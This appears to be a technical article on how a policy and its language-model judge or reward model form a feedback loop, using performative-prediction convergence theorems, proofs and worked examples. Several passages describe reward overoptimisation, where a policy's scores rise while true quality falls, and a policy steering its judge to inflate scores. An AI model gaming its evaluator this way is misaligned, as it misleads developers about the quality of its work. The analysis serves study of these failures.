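# Language-Model Judges and the Assumptions of Performative Convergence Theorems

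## How a policy and its language-model judge affect each other

A language-model judge is a language model that scores a piece of text or chooses between two. Developers use these judges where no answer key exists, as with essays, summaries or medical advice. Some judges only grade finished systems. Others supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes many outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored high. These scores change what the model writes, and so change the text the judge scores next. If developers also rewrite the judge's instructions or retrain it in response to the model's outputs, the two models form a feedback loop.

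The loop between a policy and its judge may settle, or it may cycle without end. Performative prediction is the branch of machine-learning theory about models that change the data they learn from. Its theorems show that such a loop settles if, roughly, the data respond smoothly enough to changes in the model and the learning problem is well behaved. Whether these theorems apply to a given judge depends on what changes in the loop and why.

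### The parts of the loop

The policy is the model being trained. Its parameters, written θ, determine the probability it assigns to every possible output for a given prompt. In a typical round of training, the policy writes several outputs for the same prompt, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the outputs that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. OpenAI documents this arrangement for customers, who prompt a separate model to grade the outputs of the model they are fine-tuning and set the range of scores the grader may return.

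Many judges work from a rubric, the written criteria in the judge's prompt. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives each criterion a weight, positive for a virtue and negative for a fault. The judge decides which criteria the output meets, adds up their weights, and divides by the sum of the positive weights. For example, a rubric for a medical answer might give 5 points for the right dose, 3 for advice to see a doctor and −2 for an invented citation. An answer with the right dose and an invented citation, but no advice to see a doctor, gets a reward of (5 − 2)/8 = 0.375.

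A reward model can fill the judge's place. It is a network with parameters φ that outputs a score directly and has no rubric to consult, because it has learned its standard from preference data: pairs of outputs with a label for the better one. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, use the standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers output y₀ to output y₁ at

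P(y₀ preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y₁) − R(y₀))),

where R is the reward model's score. A lead of one point therefore means a 73% chance of preference. The policy then maximises R minus a penalty, τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which grows as the policy π gives an output more probability than a reference model does. An output that has become twice as likely as it was under the reference costs 0.69τ. Developers can change a prompted judge by editing text, whereas a reward model changes only through more training.

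### Four cases

Scores that climb during a training run can have quite different causes, and the theory treats them differently.

In the simplest case, the judge is frozen, meaning that its weights, prompt and rubric stay the same throughout training. The judge then influences the policy without being influenced by it. The same output gets the same score at any step, apart from sampling noise, so scores rise only because the policy's outputs change.

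An adaptive judge changes in response to what the policy writes, and the change can be in any part of the judge. Ding and colleagues retrain a rubric-writing model at every training step but keep the model that applies the rubrics fixed. The judge as a whole is still adaptive, because the same output can score 0.8 one day and 0.5 the next. In *ARCO* (2026), the training procedure updates the evaluator's weights on the same batch of outputs as the policy. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, revise the judge's prompt as human feedback on its scores accumulates. Developers have a practical reason to use adaptive judges. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* that a fixed rubric can stop distinguishing between outputs as the policy evolves, and that the policy learns nothing from a group of outputs that all receive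 the same score.

The judge also changes when its provider replaces the model with a new version, for reasons unrelated to the policy. The policy's scores can then change even if the policy stays the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced judges with their successors without changing the prompts or research proposals. With one pair of judges, the swap replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%.

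In the remaining case, the judge is frozen, but the policy has moved to new kinds of output on which the judge's scores no longer track quality. Wolf and colleagues describe how this happens with a reward model: optimisation pushes the policy away from the outputs that produced the preference data, so the reward model has to score text unlike any it was trained on. In September 2026, Scale Labs reported the same pattern for rubrics, in which the training judge's scores rose while true quality declined.

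Researchers use "judge drift" to mean two different things. Kleinkop and colleagues use it for a fixed judge that agrees less with people as the cases change. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) uses it for a change in the judge itself, typically through an unannounced update behind an interface.

Li's method helps to tell the cases apart. Before monitoring begins, one sets aside a fixed set of items with human labels, and the current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Because the items never change, only a change in the judge can move the gap between its scores and the labels. In Li's trials, the method flagged a switch between two Gemini models as a change of judge in all 60 runs. The method misses a judge that fails only on new kinds of output, because its scores on the old items stay the same. Catching that failure takes fresh human labels on what the policy writes now. The method also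 can't distinguish an adaptive judge from a version swap, since both change the scores on the fixed items. To separate them, one has to ask whether the judge would have changed if the policy had stayed the same.

### Models that change their own data

Performative prediction starts from that counterfactual question. The standard example, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), is a bank that predicts which applicants will default on a loan. The bank charges applicants with a high predicted risk a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay, so more of them default and the prediction has helped to cause the outcome. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) add another effect, which they consider harder to fix. Customers who know about the model may change their payment patterns to improve their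 scores. When the bank retrains the model, both the customers' records and their default rates differ from what they would have been under another model.

The theory represents this with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The map combines the effects of interest rates, gaming and anything else that the deployment sets off, without specifying the mechanism. Its sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in θ.

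"Performative Prediction" (Perdomo et al., 2020) assumes that the distribution of data depends only on the deployed model, so the same model deployed at two different times produces the same distribution. This is a simplification for a bank, but a strong assumption for a judge whose rubric depends on a whole history of training.

### Stability and optimality

Once a model changes its own data, "the best model" can mean two things. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce.

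Perdomo and colleagues separate the two notions with a biased coin. A feature X equals +1 or −1, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε measures how strongly the forecast shifts the chance of heads. They take μ between 0 and 1/2, ε below 1/2 − μ, and θ between 0 and 1, which keeps the chance of heads between 0 and 1.

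Let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, and suppose a model with parameter θ is in use. In the data it produces, the chance of heads is 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X, so the best forecast for those data has the parameter μ + εθ. Retraining therefore replaces θ by 0.2 + 0.2θ. The stable point solves θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, and each round removes four fifths of the remaining distance to 0.25. When X = 1, the model at the stable point forecasts heads with probability 0.75, which is the coin's actual chance of landing heads.

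For the optimum, θ has to count twice, once in the forecast and once in the coin. The expected loss is the coin's own variance, 1/4 − (μ + εθ)², plus the square of the forecast's error, (μ + εθ − θ)². The sum simplifies to

1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is smallest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), here 1/3. The loss there is 0.1833, against 0.1875 at the stable point. Yet the optimal model is wrong about the coin. With X = 1 it forecasts 0.833, while the coin lands heads with probability 0.767. It wins because its exaggerated forecast has pushed the coin towards heads and so made it easier to predict. Anyone who retrained on its data would get θ = 0.267 and be on the way back to 0.25.

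Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two sources of a low loss. Learning fits the data as they are, and steering changes the data into something easier to fit. In the coin example, moving from 0.25 to 1/3 raises the loss by 0.0069 on the data that the stable model produces, but the resulting change in the data lowers it by 0.0111, for a net decrease of 0.0042.

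Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. One collects data under the current model, retrains, and sees whether the result is the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that certifying an optimum would require knowing how every other model performs on the data it would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data collected there never contradict the model, though a better one may exist.

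### Two ways to write the loop

A policy and its judge fit this framework in two ways, depending on which of them plays the bank.

Here the policy is the deployed model, and the judge responds to it. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) covers the general case, in which the reward function r_π depends on the policy π. How one state leads to the next may also depend on the policy, but a policy that writes a single answer to each prompt has no later states, so it affects only the judge's scores. A policy is stable if it is the best one under the scores that result from deploying it.

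Their two-action example applies to a judge with little change. Suppose a policy writes in style a with probability θ and in style b otherwise, and the judge's scores depend on how common style a is. Style a scores 1/2 − εθ and style b scores 1/2 + εθ. With ε = 0.2, the optimal policy uses style a 25% of the time, which gives scores of 0.45 and 0.55 and an average of 0.525. Style b has the higher score, so retraining against those scores drops style a altogether. Both scores then return to 0.5, and the average falls to 0.5. The stable policy therefore scores lower than the optimal one. This gap may not matter to a developer, because the optimal policy uses the lower-scoring style only to raise the judge's score for the other one. That is a clear case of steering the judge, and nothing in the example shows that the outputs have become any better.

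In this formulation, a frozen judge's scores do not depend on the policy, so the sensitivity ε is zero, and stability and optimality coincide. This remains true even when the judge scores new kinds of output inaccurately. Training may converge smoothly to a policy that the judge rates highly and people do not, because the formulation includes no human standard to compare the scores with.

The theorems' assumptions are harder to meet when the judge adapts. Mandal and colleagues assume that the change in rewards is at most a constant times the change in how often the policy takes each action. This assumption fails if a developer rewrites the rubric once scores start to bunch together, because two nearly identical policies on either side of that threshold get different rubrics. Continuously retraining a rubric generator avoids the jump, but the rubric then depends on training history as well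 as the current policy, so the same policy can face different rubrics at step 100 and step 1,000.

Wolf and colleagues reverse the roles in the loop, so that the reward model, with parameters φ, is the deployed model and the policy responds to it. D(φ) is the distribution of prompts and outputs after the policy has optimised against the reward model. A reward model is stable if retraining it on those outputs would leave it unchanged, which means the policy has found no weakness in it that new preference data would correct. When a policy moves to outputs that a frozen reward model scores inaccurately, the reward model's loss on D(φ) rises, and this rise measures a problem that is not visible in the other form.

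The weak point in applying the convergence theorems is the size of the policy's response. Wolf and colleagues note that small changes in the reward model can produce large changes in the best policy, so the map from reward model to best policy is in general not ε-sensitive. Suppose the reward model scores two outputs 0.50 and 0.49. Without a KL penalty, the best policy always writes the first output. If the second score rises by 0.02, the best policy always writes the second. The KL penalty τ makes this switch more gradual, but it also limits how far the policy can improve.

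The two forms also place different requirements on the learning problem. The theorems require a loss with enough curvature that its minimum is unique and moves gradually. When the policy is the deployed model, the expected score is linear in the policy's probabilities and has no curvature, so Mandal and colleagues add a quadratic penalty to supply it. When the reward model is the deployed model, the curvature has to come from a neural network's loss as a function of its parameters, which is harder to guarantee. The reward-model form also assumes that the judge learns by minimising some loss on the policy's outputs. This is true of a regularly retrained reward model but not of a rubric that someone edits by hand, which is covered only by the form with the policy as the deployed model.

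*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework directly to a router, a small system that decides which language model should answer a request. The current router determines which answers the system samples, and those answers provide the supervision for its next update, so the router learns from data it helped select.

Neither form has room for a version swap, because both need a distribution map that stays the same over time. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, make room for outside change by writing the data at time t as a mixture,

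D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t,

where D(θ) is the response to the deployed model, P_t is a distribution that the model does not influence, and α_t is the share of the data that comes from outside. There is then no fixed point to reach, and the most that retraining can do is follow a stable point that moves. An adaptive judge belongs in D(θ) and an outside change in P_t. A swapped judge fits less neatly than a drifting population of borrowers would, because the mixture leaves D(θ) as it was and only adds to it, while a new judge may also react to the policy in a new way.

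## What the convergence theorems assume and how the proofs use it

In the coin example, each round of retraining brought the model closer to its stable point. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the data depend weakly enough on the model and the loss function is curved strongly enough. Most later results about this kind of retraining, including those for reinforcement learning, adapt their theorem. The proof is short enough to follow line by line.

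### The theorem

Let G(θ) be the model that minimises the expected loss on data from D(θ). Each round of retraining replaces the current model θ with G(θ), and a stable point is a model for which G(θ) = θ. Theorem 3.5 of Perdomo and colleagues places one condition on the distribution map D and two on the loss ℓ(z; θ), which measures how badly the model θ does on a data point z.

The distribution map must have a finite sensitivity ε. For any two models θ and θ′,

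W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖.

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the ordinary distance between two lists of parameters, and W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. If one model puts every data point at 0.3 and another puts every point at 0.5, the W₁ distance between the two distributions is 0.2.

The loss must be smooth. Its gradient with respect to the parameters, which tells the training algorithm which way to move them, may change by at most β per unit of change in the data:

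‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

Perdomo and colleagues ask for the same bound when the parameters change and the data point stays put.

The loss must also be strongly convex:

ℓ(z; θ) ≥ ℓ(z; θ′) + ∇ℓ(z; θ′)·(θ − θ′) + (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖².

The loss rises above its tangent at any point at least as fast as a parabola of curvature γ, so it has exactly one minimum.

Under these conditions, retraining changes the distance between any two models by at most the factor ρ = εβ/γ:

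‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable point, and after t rounds the distance to it is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance. The coin example has ε = 0.2 and β = γ = 2, so ρ = 0.2, which is why each round removed four fifths of the distance.

The speed of convergence depends heavily on ρ. At this rate, cutting the distance to a hundredth of its initial value takes 7 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 44 rounds at ρ = 0.9 and 459 rounds at ρ = 0.99. If a round means collecting new preference data and retraining a reward model, a guarantee with ρ = 0.99 has little practical value.

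### The proof

Let a = G(θ) and b = G(θ′) be the models that retraining produces from two models θ and θ′. Let f be the expected loss on data from D(θ), and f′ the expected loss on data from D(θ′). Then a minimises f and b minimises f′, and the task is to bound the distance between a and b.

Curvature gives the first inequality. Since a is the minimum of f and f has curvature of at least γ, the slope of f at b must be large if b is far from a:

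(b − a)·∇f(b) ≥ γ‖a − b‖².

On the other hand, b is the minimum of f′, so f′ can't fall as one moves from b towards a. That means (b − a)·∇f′(b) ≤ 0, and subtracting this from the line above gives

(b − a)·(∇f(b) − ∇f′(b)) ≥ γ‖a − b‖².

The left side compares two gradients of the same loss at the same parameters b. They differ only in the data they average over.

Sensitivity and smoothness limit that difference. By a theorem of Kantorovich and Rubinstein, if a function changes by at most L per unit of change in z, then its averages under two distributions differ by at most L times the Wasserstein-1 distance between them. The function (b − a)·∇ℓ(z; b) changes by at most β‖a − b‖ per unit of z, and the two distributions lie at most ε‖θ − θ′‖ apart. Therefore

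γ‖a − b‖² ≤ εβ‖a − b‖ · ‖θ − θ′‖,

and dividing by γ‖a − b‖ gives the bound with ρ = εβ/γ. Deploying a different model moves the data by up to ε per unit, each unit of movement in the data pushes on the gradient by up to β, and the minimum has to travel at most 1/γ for each unit of push before the curvature balances it.

The rest follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. If a map shrinks the distance between every pair of points by a fixed factor below 1, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly from any starting point converges to it.

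The proof never uses parameter smoothness, the bound on how much the gradient changes with the parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) states the theorem without it. Parameter smoothness does matter when training takes gradient steps and stops short of the exact minimum.

The constants are also worst cases over the whole parameter set, so a single pair of neighbouring models with very different data makes ε very large, even if training never goes near them. One can restrict the set to the region the loop visits and measure ε there, but must first show that retraining stays inside it.

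### A one-line example

A loop with one parameter shows both outcomes. The loss is ½(θ − z)², and deploying θ puts every data point at z = 0.2 + εθ. Here θ could represent how heavily a policy uses headings, and z the amount of headings that an adaptive judge scores highest after seeing the policy's outputs. The gradient is θ − z, so β = γ = 1 and ρ = ε. The best model for data at z is θ = z, so retraining replaces θ with 0.2 + εθ.

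With ε = 0.5 and a start at 0, the models are 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and they approach 0.4. Each round halves the remaining distance, which matches the theorem's bound. With ε = 1.2, the models are 0, 0.2, 0.44, 0.728 and 1.074, and they grow without limit. This loop has a stable point at −1, but every round multiplies the distance from it by 1.2. With ε = 1, the models rise by 0.2 each round and there is no stable point.

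If the parameter is bounded, the runaway can end at the bound. Suppose θ can't exceed 2. With ε = 1.2 the model reaches 2 after seven rounds and stays there, because the data now sit at 2.6 and 2 is the closest the model can get. This makes 2 a stable point of the restricted problem. A policy's probabilities are also bounded, so a judge loop with ρ above 1 may produce a policy that writes in the same style every time and a training curve that looks steady, rather than numbers that grow without limit.

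Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point always exists if the parameter set is closed and bounded, the loss is convex and continuous, and ε is finite, however large. If ρ < 1 as well, there is only one such point and retraining converges to it.

### Dropping one condition at a time

Perdomo and colleagues also show that the theorem fails if any of its conditions is removed. Their simplest example breaks the sensitivity condition. The loss is (y − θ)² with θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome y is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 if θ is below ½. A model at θ = 1 produces outcomes of 0, so retraining moves θ to 0, which produces outcomes of 1 and moves θ back to 1. Repeated retraining therefore alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

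This example has no stable point because the data jump at ½, even though the loss is well behaved. The models 0.499 and 0.501 differ by 0.002 but their data differ by 1, so ε must be at least 500, and closer pairs across the jump require arbitrarily large ε. Rewriting a rubric at a score threshold, as described earlier, creates the same kind of jump.

The next example removes only the curvature of the loss. The loss is βyθ with θ between −1 and 1, and deploying θ sets y to εθ. If the current model is 0.5, then y is positive and the loss is lowest at −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, so the loss is then lowest at 1. Retraining therefore alternates between 1 and −1 from any start except 0. This happens for every positive sensitivity ε, however small, because a linear loss with any nonzero slope is lowest at an end of the range.

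Adding a quadratic term (γ/2)θ² to the loss fixes this example. Each round then multiplies θ by −ρ, where ρ = εβ/γ, as long as the result is within the range. With β = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, a model that starts at θ = 0.5 moves to −0.1, then 0.02, then −0.004. A policy's expected score is also linear, so it needs the same fix.

Smoothness is necessary as well. Perdomo and colleagues take the loss C·max(−1, yθ) + (γ/2)(θ − 1)², again with y = εθ. The quadratic term makes the loss strongly convex, but the gradient of the first term jumps where yθ = −1. With ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and C = 100, retraining from θ = 2 alternates between −5 and 2 forever. At the jump, a tiny shift in the data changes the gradient by a large amount, so a small ε doesn't guarantee convergence.

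Curvature also keeps the stable point close to the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues show that the two lie within 2Lε/γ of each other if the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data. For the coin, L is 2 and the bound is 0.4, which is nearly five times the actual gap of 0.083 between 1/4 and 1/3, even though the problem has only one parameter.

### How strict the threshold is

The rate in the theorem can't be improved without further assumptions. Khorsandi and colleagues construct a problem that satisfies the conditions and whose iterates approach the stable point no faster than ρᵗ, up to a constant. The one-line example behaves the same way, because every inequality in the proof is an equality in that example.

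Rescaling the parameters can shrink ε but leaves the ratio εβ/γ unchanged, as Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*. Doubling the scale of θ halves ε, but it also halves β, the smoothness of the gradient in the data, and divides the curvature γ by four. A measured ε is therefore meaningful only alongside β and γ for the same parameters.

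The theorem assumes full retraining, but policies learn by many small gradient steps. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the same threshold applies to gradient descent. With a suitable step size, it converges to the stable point when ρ is below 1. When ρ is 1 or more, it does not converge in some loops, whatever the step sizes.

Those are the worst loops, though, and the sensitivity ε ignores the direction in which the data move. Changing the one-line example to z = 0.2 − 1.2θ makes the judge prefer fewer headings as the policy uses more. Full retraining then gives 0, 0.2, −0.04, 0.248 and −0.098, with ever wider swings. Gradient steps of size 0.1 replace θ with 0.78θ + 0.02 and converge to 0.091. If the judge instead comes to prefer more headings as the policy uses more, as in z = 0.2 + 1.2θ, ρ is still 1.2, but gradient steps diverge for every step size.

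Pooling old data has a similar effect. Khorsandi and colleagues retrain on the combined data from the last two rounds, which raises the threshold from 1 to about 1.155 in a variant of the theory that compares models by their predictions. In the one-line example, pooling two rounds makes retraining converge for z = 0.2 − 1.2θ but not for z = 0.2 + 1.2θ.

Simulations can also converge well past the threshold. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues simulated loan applicants who adjust their records to suit the bank's model. The convergence condition there requires ε to be below roughly 0.01, but at ε = 100, a schedule that gathered more data before each redeployment still approached the stable model. So a measured ρ above 1 for a real judge removes the guarantee, but it doesn't predict that the loop will diverge.

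### The map must not change

The requirement that the map D stay the same over time is easy to miss, because Perdomo and colleagues state it in their discussion of related work and leave it out of the theorem's list of assumptions.

The last step of the proof relies on the map staying the same, because Banach's theorem concerns one map G applied repeatedly. If the map changes from round to round, each version may have ρ < 1 and its own stable point, but the model is always moving toward a point that then shifts. Suppose the stable point moves by at most m per round. Each round shrinks the gap by the factor ρ, and the stable point's movement then adds up to m, so in the long run the gap is at most m/(1 − ρ). In the one-line example with ε = 0.5, let the constant 0.2 rise by 0.01 every round. The stable point then rises by 0.02 per round, and in the long run the model trails it by 0.04.

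Memory can also break the requirement. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension by Brown and colleagues in which the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the deployed model. Its sensitivity condition limits the response to both. The proof above then works with ε(1 + β/γ) in place of ρ, which is a stricter condition. For example, suppose z = 0.2 + εz_old + εθ, where z_old is the previous position of the data. Since retraining sets θ equal to z_old, the data move to 0.2 + 2εz_old. At ε = 0.6, the loop without memory converges, while the loop with memory has a multiplier of 1.2 and diverges. A judge whose rubric builds on its earlier rubrics needs this version of the theorem, which allows about half as much sensitivity when β and γ are equal.

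### When the policy is the deployed model

Mandal and colleagues carry the argument over to reinforcement learning, with their quadratic penalty as the source of curvature. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less:

d(s, a) = expected value of Σₖ κᵏ · 1[the policy is in s and takes a at step k].

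The discount factor κ lies between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.9, the entries of d add up to 1/(1 − κ) = 10. For a policy that writes one answer to each prompt, the state is the prompt, the action is the answer, and d(s, a) is the frequency of the prompt times the probability of the answer.

Their sensitivity condition compares occupancy measures instead of parameters. If the policy's occupancy measure changes from d to d′, the table of rewards may change by at most ε_r‖d − d′‖ and the table of transition probabilities by at most ε_p‖d − d′‖. With the penalty, the objective becomes

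Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)².

The weight λ corresponds to γ. The quadratic penalty favours spreading the policy's choices evenly and, unlike the KL penalty τ, uses no reference model.

The proof of Theorem 3.5 compares two minima over the same set of models. In reinforcement learning the set itself can change, because new transition probabilities change which occupancy measures any policy can reach. Mandal and colleagues therefore work with the dual problem, which has one variable for each state and no such constraint. They show that retraining shrinks distances in the dual problem and then translate the result back. Each step of the translation brings in powers of the number of states S and of 1/(1 − κ), and their Theorem 1 guarantees convergence if

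λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5S ε_p) / (1 − κ)⁴.

With S = 100 states, a discount factor κ of 0.9 and transitions that don't respond to the policy (ε_p = 0), S^(3/2) is 1,000 and (1 − κ)⁴ is 0.0001, so λ must exceed 2.4 × 10⁸ ε_r. If the transitions are as sensitive as the rewards (ε_p = ε_r), λ must exceed about 6 × 10¹⁰ ε_r.

For example, if ε_r is 0.2, then λ is 4.8 × 10⁷. Suppose the 100 states are prompts that come up equally often, and each has two possible answers, one of which scores 0.5 more than the other. The penalised policy converges, but it picks the higher-scoring answer with a probability of about 0.50000005, so it has learned almost nothing from the judge.

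Most of this requirement on λ comes from the method of proof. If the transitions are fixed, the set of reachable occupancy measures is fixed too. Completing the square then shows that maximising the penalised objective amounts to finding the reachable d closest to r/λ. Projecting two points onto a fixed convex set never increases the distance between them. If the rewards change by at most ε_r‖d − d′‖, the new occupancy measures therefore differ by at most (ε_r/λ)‖d − d′‖, and retraining converges whenever λ > ε_r, for any number of states. This lowers the required λ by a factor of 240 million.

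The earlier two-style example, in which style a scores lower as its probability θ rises, has a single state and ε_r = 0.2. With the penalty, retraining replaces θ with 1/2 − (0.2/λ)θ, clipped to the range 0 to 1. At λ = 0.4, retraining from θ = 1 gives 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, and approaches 1/3. At λ = 0.1, which is below the sensitivity of 0.2, θ alternates between 0 and 0.5.

The penalty also changes the stable policy. Without it, the stable policy never uses style a. At λ = 0.4 it uses style a one third of the time, and at λ = 4.8, the value that Theorem 1 requires for one state and no discounting, it does so 48% of the time. A developer who raises λ to make the loop settle gets a policy that depends less on the scores.

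Mandal and colleagues also bound this loss. Measured by the rewards it brings about, the regularised policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − κ)⁶. With 100 states, κ = 0.9 and fixed transitions, the bound is a constant times 10⁹ε_r. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in total, so the bound is informative only if ε_r is around 10⁻⁸ or smaller.

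In practice a modest λ can be enough. Mandal and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid whose moves other agents could override, and varied how sharply those agents reacted to its policy. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the other agents reacted gradually but not when they reacted abruptly. At a fixed, moderate sharpness, retraining converged only when λ was large enough, and larger values made it converge faster.

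*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the result to problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features, with a similar rate of convergence. The extension still needs a quadratic penalty and a bound on sensitivity. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, notes that such sensitivity conditions are hard to verify and fail when other agents switch abruptly to their best responses, and obtains weaker guarantees without them.

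### Learning from noisy samples

The results so far assume that each round uses the exact distribution of the data, but in practice training uses only samples. Perdomo and colleagues extend Theorem 3.5 to retraining on samples under the stricter condition ρ < 1/2. Staying within a distance δ of the stable point requires a number of samples per round that grows as (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where m is the dimension of a data point. With εδ = 0.1 and m = 10, that is on the order of ten billion samples per round.

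Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoid the exponential growth by taking one gradient step per sample and redeploying after each step. They also assume that the average squared gradient is at most σ² + L² times the squared distance to the current minimum, for some constants σ and L. The expected squared distance to the stable point then falls in proportion to 1/k after k steps. Their bound has γ − εβ in place of the curvature γ, because the data's response to the model reduces the effective curvature. The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(γ − εβ)². With β = γ = 1, raising ε from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the number of steps by 25, other things being equal.

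These steps belong to a much older family of algorithms. Borkar, in *Stochastic Approximation*, gives the standard treatment, and *Asymptotic and Finite Sample Analysis of Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximations with Markovian Noise* (2024) restates the four conditions of its second chapter. The algorithm updates a list of numbers x by

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + aₙ[h(xₙ) + Mₙ₊₁],

where aₙ is the step size, h(x) is the average update at x, and M is noise. For a policy in training, x holds its parameters, h is the average change that the judge's scores call for, and M comes from the random choice of prompts and outputs and from randomness in the scores. Since x can include the judge's parameters too, this form also covers a judge that learns alongside the policy and so carries its own history.

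The average update h must be Lipschitz, meaning ‖h(x) − h(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for some finite L. In performative prediction, this follows from β-smoothness and ε-sensitivity, which give L ≤ β(1 + ε), where ε can be any finite number. A discontinuous judge also violates this condition.

The step sizes must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Steps of 1/n meet both conditions, but constant steps violate the second. In the one-line example with ε = 0.5, if noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 is added to z, a constant step size of 0.1 leaves θ fluctuating around 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.1. A step size of 0.01 reduces that standard deviation to 0.03. If the steps shrink so fast that their sum is finite, as with 1/n², the parameters may stop before they reach the stable point.

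Conditional on the past, the noise must have mean zero and variance at most K(1 + ‖xₙ‖²) for some constant K. An error in the judge's scores that depends only on the current policy doesn't violate these conditions, because it counts as part of h, but it changes where training ends up. If the judge in the one-line example always overstated z by 0.1, the loop would settle at 0.6 instead of 0.4.

Finally, the parameters must stay bounded. *Convergence Rates for Stochastic Approximation* (2023) points out that this line of proof assumes boundedness rather than deriving it. With ε = 1.2 in the one-line example, the average update is 0.2 + 0.2θ, which is Lipschitz, but the parameters go to infinity even with suitable steps and noise.

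Even with all four conditions, the conclusion is weaker than Theorem 3.5's. The parameters eventually follow the solutions of the differential equation dx/dt = h(x), which need not converge. Let x₁ be how much a policy uses a trick and x₂ how heavily its judge penalises the trick, both measured from their average levels. Use falls when the penalty is above average, and the penalty rises when use is above average, so h(x) = (−x₂, x₁). This example satisfies all four conditions. With step sizes of 1/n and no noise, the distance from the origin grows by a factor of at most 1.92 in total, and (x₁, x₂) circles the origin forever, though more and more slowly.

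Ruling this out requires a Lyapunov function, a quantity that decreases along every solution until the solution reaches a resting point. *A Stochastic Kaczmarz Algorithm for Network Tomography* (2012), following Borkar, proves convergence by combining such a function with a condition on h far from the origin that also ensures boundedness. In performative prediction, the squared distance to the stable point is a Lyapunov function when ρ < 1. It decreases at a rate of at least 2(γ − εβ) times its current value, by the same two inequalities as in the proof of Theorem 3.5.

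The theory also allows some memory in the data. *Stochastic approximation in non-markovian environments revisited* (2026) adds a random process whose next value depends on its current value and on x. The process's transition probabilities must be Lipschitz in x, and h is then an average over its long-run behaviour. A judge's accumulated feedback could count as such a process if it would settle into a steady pattern with the policy held fixed.

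### The conditions as questions about a judge

For a policy and its judge, the conditions come down to the following checks. Most guarantees need only some of them.

| Condition | In symbols | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | D depends only on θ | Does the same policy get the same scores early and late in training? |
| Lipschitz response | W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖ | Do nearly identical policies face nearly identical scores, with no thresholds or sudden switches? |
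| Smooth loss | gradient changes by at most β per unit of data | Can a small change in outputs or labels cause a large change in the update? |
| Curvature | γ > 0, or a penalty λ > 0 | Does the training objective have a single minimum, and how much does a penalty distort it? |
| Weak enough response | ρ = εβ/γ < 1 | Are the measured constants small enough, all in the same units? |
| Step sizes | Σaₙ infinite, Σaₙ² finite | Does the learning rate shrink, and slowly enough? |
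| Noise | zero mean given the past, bounded variance | Do the judge's errors average out, or do they favour some outputs? |
| Boundedness and rest | ‖xₙ‖ bounded, with a Lyapunov function | Can the policy and judge run away together or chase each other in a circle? |

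## Whether prompt-sensitive judges respond smoothly to a changing policy

A language-model judge may change its verdict when someone rewords its instructions or leaves a typo in them. This does not by itself violate the Lipschitz condition, which limits how much the judge's scores can change when the policy changes, because rewording the instructions does not change the policy.

A judge's sensitivity to its prompt matters for the convergence theorems only if the prompt changes with the policy, for instance because it contains some of the policy's outputs. A loop's data can change smoothly with the policy even if the judge scores one sentence 0.9 and a near copy 0.2, and they can jump even if the judge is perfectly consistent.

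### A frozen judge adds no sensitivity

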